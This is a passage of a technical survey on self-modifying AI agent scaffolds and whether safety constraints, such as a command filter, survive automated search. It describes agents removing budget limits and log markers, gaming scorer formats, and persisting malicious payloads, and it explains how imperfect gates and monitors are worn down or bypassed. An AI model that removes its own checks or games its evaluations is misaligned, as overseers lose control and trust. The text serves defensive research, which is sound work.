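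If scaffold searches behave similarly, tampering would spread most easily once real improvements become hard to find, which is often late in a run. The formula also assumes that agents choose which programs to read at random from all those that pass. A proposer that concentrates on the highest-scoring variants would come across a score-raising trick more often than one that chooses at random.

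## When the search can rewrite its own rules of improvement

The simple selection model used earlier kept three things fixed: how often the proposer drops a safety hook, how the evaluator computes scores, and how scores determine which variants have descendants. Some systems let the search rewrite one or more of these. If the search can rewrite the proposer, safety hooks may be dropped more or less often from one generation to the next. If it can rewrite the evaluator, a variant can score higher without doing anything better. If it can rewrite the selection rule, variants can influence which others have descendants.

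A rough calculation shows how much a writable proposer could matter. Suppose the proposer drops the command filter in 0.1% of rewrites when its instructions include a rule to preserve the filter, and in 5% when they don't. If nobody can edit the rule, the filter has a 95% chance of surviving 50 rewrites. If each rewrite also has a 1% chance of dropping the rule, that chance falls to 70%. With no rule at all, it is 8%. These figures leave out selection, which could raise or lower them.

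### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that can rewrite all of its own software, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with one routine for acting in the world and another that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms describing the hardware, the environment, the original software, the costs and rewards of actions, and a utility function u, which is typically the expected total of future rewards. The program carries out a rewrite only when it has proved that

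u(rewrite now) > u(continue unchanged)

Keeping the current software includes continuing to search for other rewrites, so the proof also shows that waiting for a better one has no advantage. The new software need not contain the old proof searcher, but the proof must already account for how the change will affect all later changes.

The proof requirement protects a constraint only if the utility function gives the constraint some value. Suppose u counts completed tasks and subtracts a penalty for computation, as Schmidhuber allows. The command filter takes a little time to check each command. If it never affects a task, removing it doesn't change the score in a benchmark search that ignores running time. In a Gödel machine, however, removing it increases u by saving computation, and the proof requirement would then make the deletion more reliable.

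Suppose u also counts the damage from destructive commands. If the filter loses two tasks in every hundred and prevents one destructive command in every thousand tasks, deleting it is an improvement unless u treats a destructive command as at least as bad as losing 20 tasks. If the axioms describe a benchmark that runs in disposable containers, where destructive commands harm nobody, the machine could prove that the filter is useless even though u counts damage. And even if both u and the axioms are right, the machine may still replace the filter with a more efficient one that prevents the same damage, since the proof concerns outcomes and not particular lines of code.

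The machine must also ignore any improvement it cannot prove, so a filter might last only because the machine cannot prove that deleting it helps. Schmidhuber describes a relaxed version that accepts rewrites that are provably no worse than continuing. Under that rule, any acceptable rewrite could remove a filter that has no effect on u.

### Gödel Agent

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, kept the idea of a program that rewrites its own improvement procedure, but replaced proofs with a language model's judgment and test results. Their agent consists of a policy π, which solves tasks, and a learning algorithm I, which changes the policy. Given a written goal g and a measured performance r, one update is

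(π′, I′) = I(π, I, r, g), with r = U(E, π)

where U is the function that measures performance in the environment E. The algorithm I produces its own successor, so the agent can change how it will make later changes.

The language model starts with four kinds of action:

- read the agent's current code from the memory of the running Python program
- test the current policy and receive its score
- write new code into memory, replacing functions while the program runs
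- start another round of improvement with the new code

In the formula, U and g stay outside the part the agent rewrites, but the boundary is less clear in the implementation. The agent can read and change variables and functions in its Python process, and its goal prompt lists the evaluation function among the functions in the agent's own module. The prompt also grants "unrestricted access to modify logic, run code, and manipulate the environment". The researchers measured the final results separately, on questions they had not used for feedback.

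In the main experiments, GPT-4o rewrote the agent and GPT-3.5 answered the questions. The agent reached 64.2% on MGSM, the set of multilingual maths problems, compared with 53.4% for Meta Agent Search. Without restrictions it reached 90.6%. Yin and colleagues attribute the unrestricted version's gains mainly to the agent calling stronger models, such as GPT-4o, in some tasks, which it was allowed to do. But if only an editable line of code had limited the agent to GPT-3.5, deleting that line could have raised its MGSM score by as much as 26 points.

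The agent's changes to itself often made it worse. In 100 trials on MGSM, 92% included a temporary drop in performance, and 14% ended with a worse policy than they started with. Another 4% stopped unexpectedly, usually because the agent had changed its improvement module in a way that prevented further changes.

Yin and colleagues recommend sandboxes, limits on what an agent may modify, and human oversight as self-modifying agents become more capable. They measured task performance but did not test whether a safety rule survives when an agent rewrites itself.

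### HyperAgents

HyperAgents, the successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, removes the older system's fixed prompt, which tells o1 how to diagnose a failure and describe the next improvement. *Hyperagents* describes each agent as a single program with two parts: a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that edits both parts.

1. A fixed rule picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
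2. The parent's meta agent receives the location of its code, the results of earlier evaluations and the number of rounds left. Its initial instruction is simply to modify any part of the codebase.
3. It edits the task agent, itself or both, within a time limit.
4. A fixed evaluator tests the child on a few tasks, and on more if the child does well enough.
5. The child enters the archive if it is a valid program.

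The meta agent may change prompts, tools, memory, logging, error handling and the number and order of model calls. The evaluator, task data, model, number of rounds and parent selection stay fixed in the main experiments, partly to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation.

| Part of the system | Darwin Gödel Machine | HyperAgents | Gödel Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that solves tasks | Editable | Editable | Editable |
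| Procedure for deciding what to improve | Fixed | Editable | Editable |
| Rule for choosing parents | Fixed | Fixed, except in a side experiment | None, because each version follows from the last |
| Evaluator | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed in the formula, but runs in the same program as the agent |
| Model weights | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

Whether the search can edit its own procedure for deciding what to improve could matter for safety. A designer could add "keep the command filter" to the fixed prompt of the Darwin Gödel Machine, and no descendant could delete that sentence. In HyperAgents, the same sentence would be in the meta agent's editable code.

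An editable meta agent can also add useful checks. On a task of predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, one agent predicted acceptance for 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. The meta agent had written code to detect such lopsided predictions, and accuracy rose to 63% after a correction. This check helped raise the score, whereas a command filter might not.

Improvement methods can carry over to new tasks. *Hyperagents* took agents that had evolved on paper review and robot control and used them to develop graders for olympiad mathematics. After 50 rounds, accuracy had typically risen by 0.63. The gain was 0.62 when only the meta agent came from the earlier runs, and 0.10 when only the task agent did. A meta agent that had learned to preserve or remove checks might therefore keep doing so in a new search, though the experiment did not test this.

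The meta agents also built their own records of past performance. An error in such a record could misdirect later edits even if the official evaluator works correctly. This may partly explain why the audit described earlier found so many evaluation faults in HyperAgents, even though its official evaluator was outside the agents' reach.

### Letting agents choose the parents

In a side experiment, the newest agent in the archive chose the next parents, using a rule that it could rewrite. The rule began as a random choice. Within a few rounds of every run, the agents had replaced it with a version of a standard method that gives each agent the value

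score + w √[ln(C + 1) / (c + 1)]

where c is the number of children that the agent has, C is the total number of children and w sets the size of the bonus for agents with few children. Later versions added bonuses for diversity and explored more widely when progress stalled.

The best agents scored 0.491 on average over paper review and robot control, compared with 0.428 for random selection and 0.532 for the handwritten rule used in the main experiments. These differences were not statistically significant. The experiment shows that agents can redesign how the search uses scores. Because the evaluator stayed fixed, it does not show what happens when agents can rewrite the scores. It suggests a risk for any safety condition in the selection rule. For example, if the rule allows only agents with a working filter to become parents, a later agent could write a rule without that condition.

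The safeguards in *Hyperagents* were outside the agents' code. The agents ran in containers with a restricted workspace, no general access to outside networks, and limits on time, memory and computation. The researchers supervised the experiments, kept the final test tasks hidden, and logged all prompts, tool calls and code changes. They acknowledge that hidden test tasks do not stop agents from gaming the training score, and that such systems could eventually change faster than people can audit them. They also expect safety to depend increasingly on how well the evaluation captures what people want. The experiments compared task scores and did not measure refusal rates or whether safety rules survived.

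### Optimizer-optimizee collapse

Lin and colleagues argue that self-modification removes the usual separation between a system and the mechanisms that secure it. They call this optimizer-optimizee collapse. In their notation, an agent's architecture W consists of a workflow, communication protocols, objectives with limits on change, and an operator A that produces the next architecture:

W′ = A(W, φ, r)

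Here φ is the score and r is the raw feedback. Because A is part of W, a change to the architecture can change the operator that makes the next change. If the command filter is also part of W, the operator can change the filter too.

This argument is correct about checks that the search can edit. For example, some rewrites of the Self-Taught Optimizer dropped its budget limits. But selection favors removing an editable check only if doing so raises the score.

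Selection also acts differently on different parts of the code. If a HyperAgents meta agent has a rule to preserve the filter, the rule may affect the scores of that agent's descendants but not the agent's own score. The search would therefore lose the rule at first because an edit left it out, not because selection favored agents without it. Selection tends to protect the code that edits programs, because an agent that breaks this code may have no working descendants. In Gödel Agent, such damage ended the run.

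Every implemented system has some fixed boundary, as *Hyperagents* points out, so Lin and colleagues go too far when they sometimes describe self-evolving agents as having no component that is safe from modification. They themselves say that the collapse is weaker when designers control the outer loop. They put the Darwin Gödel Machine among the strongest cases because its agents edit their own code. But its archive, evaluator and rule for choosing parents are fixed, so by their own distinction it seems closer to the weaker cases.

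They also cite Yin and colleagues' Gödel Agent when arguing that evolution can find that weakening safety checks improves the score. That paper describes an agent that is free to weaken its checks, but no case in which it removed one, so the citation supports only the possibility.

The argument fails for a check that outside software enforces. An agent in HyperAgents can delete a time limit from its own code or call the model more often, but the outer program still stops the round when time runs out. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend placing critical constraints where the optimiser cannot change them, much as hardware protects an operating system's memory from ordinary programs. OpenClaw's approval step, described earlier, succeeded in a way consistent with this advice, although the step was tested against planted attacks rather than selection for higher scores.

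An outside check restricts only what it covers. A sandbox may allow one tool to read files and another to send email, and an agent could combine the two to leak private data. The sandbox used during the search also does not carry over when someone installs the scaffold elsewhere. If the agent keeps rewriting itself after installation, even a thorough safety test applies only to the version tested.

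### The case for goal preservation

There is a decision-theoretic argument that a self-modifying agent might protect its constraints. Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI agents will try to prevent changes to their utility functions, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model.

Suppose an agent has a utility function u and considers replacing it with v. It expects a successor with v to choose the actions that are best according to v. If it keeps u, its successor will choose the actions that are best according to u. The agent compares the two futures using its present function:

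expected u if it adopts v ≤ expected u if it keeps u

A successor that maximizes v might happen to score as well on u as one that maximizes u, but it cannot score higher. This assumes that both successors have the same abilities and that nobody rewards the switch from u to v itself. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, the agent modifies itself only if doing so strictly increases expected value, so it never changes its utility function. The paper notes that this agrees with the Gödel machine, which must also evaluate a rewrite by its current utility function.

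The conclusion depends on the agent judging the future by its present goals. If it instead used whatever utility function it would have later, it could install one that gives every outcome the highest possible value, and then expect a perfect future without doing anything useful. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) formally models each action as having two parts, one that affects the world and one that determines what the agent becomes. In one model the agent chooses its next policy, and in the other it chooses its next utility function. Some pitfalls occur only in the second model. An agent with only one policy to choose from is an ordinary agent that cannot modify itself, much like an agent with a read-only scaffold.

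An agent that cares about avoiding damage would expect a successor without the command filter to destroy more files, so it would keep the filter or replace it with something at least as good. But an agent that cares only about benchmark tasks would have no such reason to keep it. By the same argument, this second agent would preserve its interest in the benchmark, and might resist a designer who tried to add a concern for damage later.

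### Why a search may not protect its goals

A benchmark-driven search differs from this ideal agent because no single part of it both holds the goals and decides which changes to keep. The language model proposes a change, but the search program keeps or favours variants according to their scores, without checking whether a child fits its parent's goals. Even if one parent consistently preserves the filter, another can produce a child without it, and the program may favour that child.

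The proposer may also fail to predict what its edit will do. The decision-theory argument assumes that an agent can predict its successor's behaviour. Gödel Agent's performance often dropped, and it occasionally destroyed its own improvement module, which shows how poorly a language model can predict the effects of its edits. A model might value the filter and still accidentally omit it while rewriting the shell tool, as in the earlier example.

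A model's values could still protect a constraint. The search does not change the weights, so a trained tendency to preserve safety checks remains in every round, even if the meta agent's instructions change, whereas a written rule in an editable prompt can be removed. The model still has to recognise what the filter is for, notice that an edit would weaken it, and treat that as important enough to avoid the edit despite instructions to raise the score. The scaffold affects all three because it determines what the model reads. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour varied between self-modifying systems in the security experiments described earlier.

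Even a reliable proposer will sometimes make a mistake, such as omitting the filter. If the omission raises the score, the search may build on that variant, and later proposers will start from code that has no filter to preserve.

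## Ways to keep constraints through the search

To preserve the command filter throughout the search, a designer can store it where the search cannot change it, penalize variants that remove it, test variants before keeping them, or review changes and undo the bad ones. Developers already use all of these methods, but mostly to keep performance scores accurate, and far fewer have used them to protect a safety hook.

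### Enforcement outside the writable files

The most direct protection is to take the filter out of the search space. A program outside the scaffold receives each shell command, checks it and only then runs it, and the agent's account has no permission to change that program. Luo, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessBank*, divide the scaffold H into a fixed kernel K and an editable surface X:

H = K ∪ X, K ∩ X = ∅

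Their kernel can hold the code that scores variants, keeps records and runs the search. A command filter could go there too.

If a protected file has to sit among writable ones, the outer program can store its hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, and refuse to run any variant whose copy doesn't match. The check takes little compute, but it rejects good edits along with bad ones, so the protected code needs a file of its own. The log markers that node 114 removed were in the agent's main file, where a hash check would have rejected every useful edit as well. A matching hash also doesn't prove that anything still uses the file, since the search could leave the filter intact and delete the line that calls it.

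Some designers let the search edit the safety checks. *HarnessForge* (2026) lists "validity guards" on the agent's actions among the parts that its search may rewrite. Before testing a new variant, the program checks that required fields are present, that it can read the tool definitions and that every action name matches a real tool. A variant with a weaker guard would pass these checks. The system in *HarnessX* (2026) has stricter rules about what each component may change, and it stops the run if a component breaks them. These rules keep the program working but don't protect any particular safeguard. A component that runs just before a tool call is allowed to change the approval flag, and the search is allowed to remove components altogether.

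A check can also fail because it doesn't cover the route changes take. Hermes, the agent framework in which all 40 malicious payloads persisted, had its own security scanner. Lin and colleagues report that it blocked only one of the 40 on the path the agent uses to update itself.

In their Darwin Gödel Machine paper, Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not build or test, a part of the system that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate the rest and halt it. They suggest it because a self-modifying agent may have no incentive to keep written safety principles. This part would need to monitor the agent independently, since it could not rely on logs that the agent writes. It would also need a rule for when to halt the system. Halting a variant that has lost its filter is easy to program, but halting one that has become more willing to write malware requires tests of that behaviour.

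For the same reason, outside enforcement protects the hook better than the behaviour the hook was meant to secure. The filter may still block the Unix command for deleting a directory while the agent deletes the same directory from a Python script. A sandbox that limits which files any process can write to would stop both, but only for the files it covers. Neither would restore the refusals that AFlow's evolved workflow lost, because that workflow had no filter to remove. The searches described so far mostly ran in sandboxes, but their published results measure task scores, so they are little evidence of whether selection produces agents that get around such barriers.

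### Counting safety in selection

Gong and colleagues recommend building security checks into the choice of variants, and they compare this to constraint handling in evolutionary optimisation, where some candidates break rules that the final solution must obey. Let S(h) be the score of variant h in percentage points and V(h) its number of violations per 100 tasks. Three common approaches are:

- Penalty: rank variants by S(h) − wV(h), where w is the weight of a violation.
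- Rejection: discard every variant with V(h) above zero.
- Safety first: prefer the variant with the lower V(h), and compare scores only if the violations are equal.

Suppose the coding agent solves 40% of tasks with the command filter and 42% without it. Without the filter, it runs one destructive command per 200 tasks, so V is 0.5.

| Rule | With the filter | Without the filter | Variant preferred |
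|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 40 | 42 | Without |
| Penalty, w = 1 | 40 | 41.5 | Without |
| Penalty, w = 10 | 40 | 37 | With |
| Rejection | Allowed | Discarded | With |
| Safety first | 0 violations | 0.5 violations | With |

A penalty weight of 1 is too small to keep the filter. The weight has to exceed 2/0.5 = 4, which means that one destructive command must count for more than four failed tasks. If the filter lowered the score by 10 points instead of 2, the weight would have to exceed 20. A designer who sets the weight before knowing how much the filter lowers the score may set it too low.

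All three rules also depend on violations showing up during testing. An agent that runs a destructive command once in 200 tasks on average has a 74% chance of running none in 60 tasks, and a 37% chance of running none in 200. If none showed up, each rule would treat the variant without the filter as perfectly safe and prefer it for its higher score. Adding benchmark tasks reduces this risk slowly. Tests that tempt the agent to do damage are much more efficient. If the agent without the filter fails one in five of them, its chance of passing 50 in a row is about one in 70,000.

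Rejecting every variant that commits a violation works badly when the search starts from an unsafe agent. If a typical variant commits a violation in 3% of tasks, a test on 200 tasks would reject 99.8% of variants, leaving the search almost none to build on. Ranking variants by safety first avoids this, because a variant with a 2% violation rate ranks above one with 3%, but it can reward an agent for doing nothing. *Evolution Under Fire* reports that when an agent running on GPT-4o-mini used a defence called CaMeL, none of 560 attacks succeeded, but the agent also completed none of the 60 ordinary tasks.

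### Experiments that measured safety and performance together

*Evolution Under Fire* deals with this problem by requiring a minimum level of usefulness. Its agents read emails and web pages that may contain an attacker's instructions. A variant can become a parent only if it stays about as useful as the original scaffold. The program keeps a range of trade-offs among the variants that qualify. It excludes any variant that another matches or beats on every measure.

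With GPT-4o-mini, the chosen scaffold reduced successful attacks from 282 to 17 of 560. The number of tasks the agent completed rose from 27 to 28 of 60 ordinary tasks and from 202 to 219 of 560 tasks under attack, but success on a further set of 28 cases fell from 28 to 25. The scaffold also reduced successful attacks on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model that was not part of the search, from 180 to 5, while ordinary tasks completed fell from 41 to 39.

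On a second benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, safety did cost something. Unsafe outcomes fell from 82.6% to 62.0%, but helpfulness fell from 54.8% to 48.3%.

The same work tries to keep the safety tests from becoming outdated. Once the search has found good defences, a second search writes new attacks against them. It keeps an attack only if the attack succeeds while the agent still completes the user's task, which rules out attacks that simply break the agent. Of 82 attacks it kept, 43 also succeeded against all four other scaffolds tested. The program then uses these attacks in the next round of selection.

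*Harmony Harness* compares several rules for combining the two aims. The agents wrote code that had to pass functional tests and resist known exploits. These are the results on the 30 tasks used in the search, averaged over three runs:

| Rule for keeping variants | Working code | Secure code | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 66.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Performance only | 73.3% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
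| Fixed safety threshold | 70.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Weighted sum | 70.0% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| Largest shortfall | 76.7% | 93.3% | 76.7% |

The threshold rule did poorly because it rejects variants below the threshold but treats all those above it as equally safe, so the search stops selecting for better security once variants pass. A threshold could also let the search remove the command filter. If the limit were one destructive command per 100 tasks, the agent without the filter would meet it.

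The last rule in the table looks at whichever aim lags furthest behind the best result so far. If zⱼ is the best value seen for aim j, fⱼ(h) the value for variant h and λⱼ the weight of the aim, the program minimises

g(h) = maxⱼ λⱼ |zⱼ − fⱼ(h)|

Suppose the best values so far are 80 for working code and 95 for security, and the weights are equal. A weighted sum ranks a variant with 80 and 75 above one with 72 and 82, because its total is 155 rather than 154. This rule ranks the second, more secure variant higher, because its largest shortfall from the best values is 13 points rather than 20. The search runs the rule with several sets of weights at once. In the last column, the rule beats the weighted sum by only two tasks out of 30, so the ranking of the two is uncertain.

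Security gains also shrank on unfamiliar tasks. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that combined performance and security in one score gained 20 points of security on the tasks used in the search and nothing on unfamiliar ones. Harmony Harness gained 36.6 points on the search tasks and 20.0 on unfamiliar ones. A Meta-Harness search that scored only performance lowered security on unfamiliar tasks by 3.4 points on one benchmark (one task) and 7.1 on another (two tasks). A designer who tests safety on the same cases throughout the search could therefore overestimate how well it will carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

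*SHE* (2026) also reports a search that made a scaffold safer without making it less useful, and the improvement carried over to three other models. These experiments show that a search can improve safety when the selection rule includes it. But they started with weakly protected agents, which left room to improve both safety and usefulness. None of the experiments tracked whether a particular existing hook, such as a command filter, survived.

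### What existing gates check

A gate tests each new variant before the search may build on it. As described earlier, *Self-Harness*, by Zhang and colleagues, accepts an edit only if it improves performance on at least one of two task sets and harms it on neither. The proposer sees records of failures on the first set but not on the second. The search improved performance in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. The results on the second set may be somewhat optimistic because the gate used that set to choose the edits.

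This gate tests only performance, so it would accept an edit that removes the command filter and lets the agent pass one more task. The search can still add limits when they help with the tasks. In one run, it turned on a previously disabled control that tells the agent to change its approach after 50 tool messages. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that higher-stakes changes would need a stronger gate than pass rates.

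HarnessBank has a more demanding gate, with four checks on a sample of tasks:

1. The test environment worked, so that a crash doesn't count as the agent's failure.
2. The new code actually ran at least once.
3. The improvement over the parent is statistically significant, with a z-score of at least 1.96.
4. The variant scores higher than its parent.

None of these checks concerns safety, and they could reject a new safety hook. A new command filter that never raises the score would fail the third and fourth checks. If its code reports activity only when it blocks a command, it would also fail the second check on a benchmark without dangerous commands.

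The gate does make accidental losses less likely. On Terminal-Bench 2, switching off the significance check let two variants with no real improvement into the archive, and the search ran to its limit of 20 rounds instead of stopping after 10. Such a variant could lack a filter that doesn't affect the score. Luo and colleagues also compared HarnessBank with the ungated Darwin Gödel Machine on five benchmarks. HarnessBank improved significantly on four and the Darwin Gödel Machine on one. The ungated search once chose a variant that scored 73.3% in a single run on 15 tasks but 53.3% when retested. The gates may not explain the whole difference, because Claude Opus 4.8 proposed HarnessBank's changes and the Darwin Gödel Machine apparently used the weaker Qwen3.6-27B.

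Newer work still mostly uses performance as the standard for judging updates. *Raven* (2026) uses HarnessBank's approach, with a fixed evaluator and a final test on unseen tasks. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a reliable update as one that raises the expected reward on users' tasks, so a harmful update could count as reliable if the reward ignores the harm. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists enforcing safety conditions during scaffold evolution as a topic for future research.

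*SafeEvolve* (2026) has a gate that tests safety. It runs the parent and the new variant on the same tasks and rejects the variant if safety, success on harmless tasks or the quality of execution gets worse. A designer could use such a gate to preserve the command filter's purpose by including tasks that encourage the agent to run destructive commands. The designer would have to hide the test cases from the proposer, for the same reason as the scoring functions discussed earlier.

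### What regression checks miss

A regression check can miss a gradual decline. The gate in HarnessX rejects any edit that makes the agent fail a task it had solved before, but a task counts as solved if the agent succeeds in either of two attempts. If the chance of success in one attempt falls from 90% to 60%, the chance of at least one success in two falls only from 99% to 84%, so the gate would detect the decline only 16% of the time.

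This probably contributed to a failure in a customer-service test. Over five rounds, the search added one reminder after another to the agent's instructions, and the gate accepted them all. Compliance rose from 89.5% to 100% and then fell to 94.7%. A sixth reminder conflicted with the earlier ones and reduced compliance to 80.7%. No single edit broke the gate's rule. In another run, the gate accepted an edit that raised accuracy from 74.8% to 79.6%, partly because some answers exploited the format the scorer expected. A review of the run records found the exploit one round later.

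Edits that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two updates. One adds Bob to a list of authorised people, and the other adds a bank account to those that people on the list can open. Either update alone is harmless, but together they give Bob access to the account.

To see how often this happens, they took updates to memory, prompts, skills and tools from ordinary, non-malicious improvement methods and tested them in pairs. They ran the agent with neither update, with each one alone and with both, and counted only pairs in which each update alone was safe and kept the agent useful. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, 22 of 157 such pairs were unsafe together. On two other benchmarks, the counts were 2 of 11 and 19 of 1,243. They also found 18 sets of three updates that caused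 harm only when all three were present.

*Self-Harness* has a gap of this kind. If several edits pass the gate in the same round, the program merges them, and the merged scaffold does not have to pass the gate itself. Testing the merged version would close that gap, but testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. With three kinds of component and n stored versions of each, the number of combinations across components is

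3n² + n³

which is 1,300 for n = 10. Zhang, Liu and colleagues instead keep a record of which components may interact dangerously and check those combinations while the agent runs, before it acts. This reduced the share of unsafe pairs to at most 1.27% on each benchmark, with safety checks on 20% to 34% of actions. A monitor like this would have to sit outside the scaffold, or the search could remove it too.

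### How repeated attempts wear a gate down

An imperfect gate becomes less protective as the search goes on. GPT-5.6 Luna, the auditor that Wang and colleagues used on published runs, missed 25.1% of the planted tampering when it had to find it unaided. Suppose a gate misses bad variants at that rate. If f is the miss rate and n the number of independent bad attempts, the probability that at least one gets through is

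1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Bad attempts | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 94% |

A much better gate has the same problem in a longer search. If it misses 2% of bad changes, the chance that it lets at least one through reaches 64% after 50 bad attempts. One miss may be enough to remove a constraint from later variants, because they inherit the change and the gate compares them with a parent that already has it.

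Real attempts are rarely independent. Repeating an edit won't get it through if the gate always catches that kind, but if the gate has a blind spot for some kind of edit, every edit of that kind will pass. A proposer that reads the reasons for earlier rejections may find the blind spot sooner. A check can also catch a bad edit in one candidate and miss it in a descendant, as happened in DoorDash's prompt-compression search.

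A second gate helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two independent gates each miss 25.1% of bad attempts, together they would miss 6.3%, and the chance that at least one of ten bad attempts gets through would fall from 94% to 48%. Two language models with similar training would probably miss some of the same attempts, so the real benefit would be smaller.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) offers another remedy. It sets a limit on the probability of ever accepting a bad update during the whole run and divides that probability among the tests. If the limit is 5%, for instance, test t could have an allowance of

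0.05 / [t(t + 1)]

The first test then has a false-acceptance rate of 2.5% and the tenth a rate of 0.045%. These rates add up to no more than 5% however long the search continues. Later updates need stronger evidence, so the search misses more real improvements and needs more testing.

In that work, a bad update is one that doesn't improve the chosen measure. If the measure is task success, removing a filter that blocks legitimate work counts as a good update. The same method could protect safety if each test required evidence that violations had not increased, but the published experiments use numerical and synthetic problems and do not test this.

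### Review, lineage and rollback

Some bad edits will pass any gate, so the designer also needs a way to find and reverse them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive served this purpose for node 114. For each accepted edit, HarnessX records the changed parts and the expected effect, and keeps an earlier version to return to. It can also require human approval for risky edits, though the experiments did not use this feature.

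Gong and colleagues propose a fuller scheme with four controls. They drew its principles from other research and have not tested the scheme as a whole.

- *Modification boundaries* set out what the system may change. An agent might propose new skills but have no power to edit security tests or expand its own permissions.
- *Gating before acceptance* keeps a new version in a separate branch until tests have covered its safety, its performance and the components that depend on it.
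- *Independent authorisation* separates the power to propose an update from the power to approve it. If an update changes the evaluator or the approval process, someone or something that the update cannot replace must approve it.
- *Traceability and recovery* link each accepted update to its source, test results, verifier, changes in permissions and later dependents.

They want these controls to be stricter for changes that could spread further. A new prompt for one task would need less scrutiny than a change to code that every later variant uses.

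Records of rejected variants are useful too, because they can show whether selection itself favours risk. Gong and colleagues define the shift caused by selection as

Δ = Σ pₖrₖ − Σ qₖrₖ

where rₖ is the measured risk of candidate k, qₖ its share of the proposals and pₖ its share after selection. Suppose a proposer offers two variants equally often, with harmful-action rates of 10% and 30%. If the search always keeps the second, the average risk rises from 20% to 30%, a shift of 10 percentage points. A designer could calculate the same figure for variants with and without the command filter, and learn whether the filter is disappearing because the proposer omits it or because selection favours its absence. The proposer should probably not see these records, since it might copy the rejected cheats.

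Rollback can restore a lost constraint, but if a variant lost the filter in round 12 and nobody noticed until round 70, returning to round 11 would discard every later improvement in that lineage. Putting the filter back into the latest variant preserves those improvements, but later code may depend on the filter's absence, so the repaired variant needs new tests. The effects of the loss may also have spread. Gong and colleagues point out that deleting an unsafe source can leave behind skills or workflows that the agent derived from it. They recommend isolating or retesting everything that may depend on the source, then continuing to test in case the fault returns. Rollback also can't undo what the agent has already done, such as deleting a user's files.

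### Costs and the loss of discoveries

Automated review of code changes is much cheaper than the search itself. In the localisation test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 14 cents per change. At that price, checking all 80 changes in a Darwin Gödel Machine run would cost about $11. Behavioural tests cost more because the program has to run every variant on extra tasks, and human review costs even more. Designers can reduce both costs by testing in stages, as *Evolution Under Fire* does, with inexpensive checks first and full safety tests only for the variants that pass.

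A more serious objection is that strict limits prevent discoveries. Searches often improve by passing through worse versions. A gate that rejected every drop in performance would have discarded two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent. In another example, HarnessX used a gate that tested each edit to a single scaffold against all the tasks in GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks. With GPT-5.4, the scaffold never rose above 73.8% in 15 rounds and ended at 49.5%, so the strict rule neither improved performance nor preserved it.

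HarnessX recovered the gains by changing how it applied the rule. If an edit helped some tasks and harmed others, the program created a second scaffold for the tasks that benefited and tested later edits only on the tasks assigned to each scaffold. Accuracy reached 87.4%, and the search used 108 million tokens instead of 144 million. (The program measured these results on the same tasks that it used for the search.)

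The search can be stricter about safety than about performance. It could accept a variant that solves fewer tasks, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, while still requiring it to pass the destructive-command tests. It could even keep an unsafe variant in the archive as a source of ideas, as long as the variant runs in a sandbox and any descendant must pass the safety tests before anyone uses it. This would restrict the search less, but more descendants would start without the filter, and the final safety tests would have to catch more unsafe variants.

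If a designer locks the filter's code, the search can't repair a filter that blocks too much. The designer could instead let the search propose changes to the filter and send them through a separate approval process, which would test the filter on harmless commands as well as dangerous ones.

The experiments that measured both aims suggest that the loss of performance is often small, and *Evolution Under Fire* found a slight gain on one benchmark. But the drop in helpfulness on Agent-SafetyBench shows that there is sometimes a loss. Users also wouldn't want some of the lost performance. If a variant gains two points by running commands that the user has forbidden, rejecting it lowers the benchmark score but takes away nothing the user could safely use. The user does lose something if the gain came from harmless clean-up work that the filter had been blocking, and a better filter would recover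 it.
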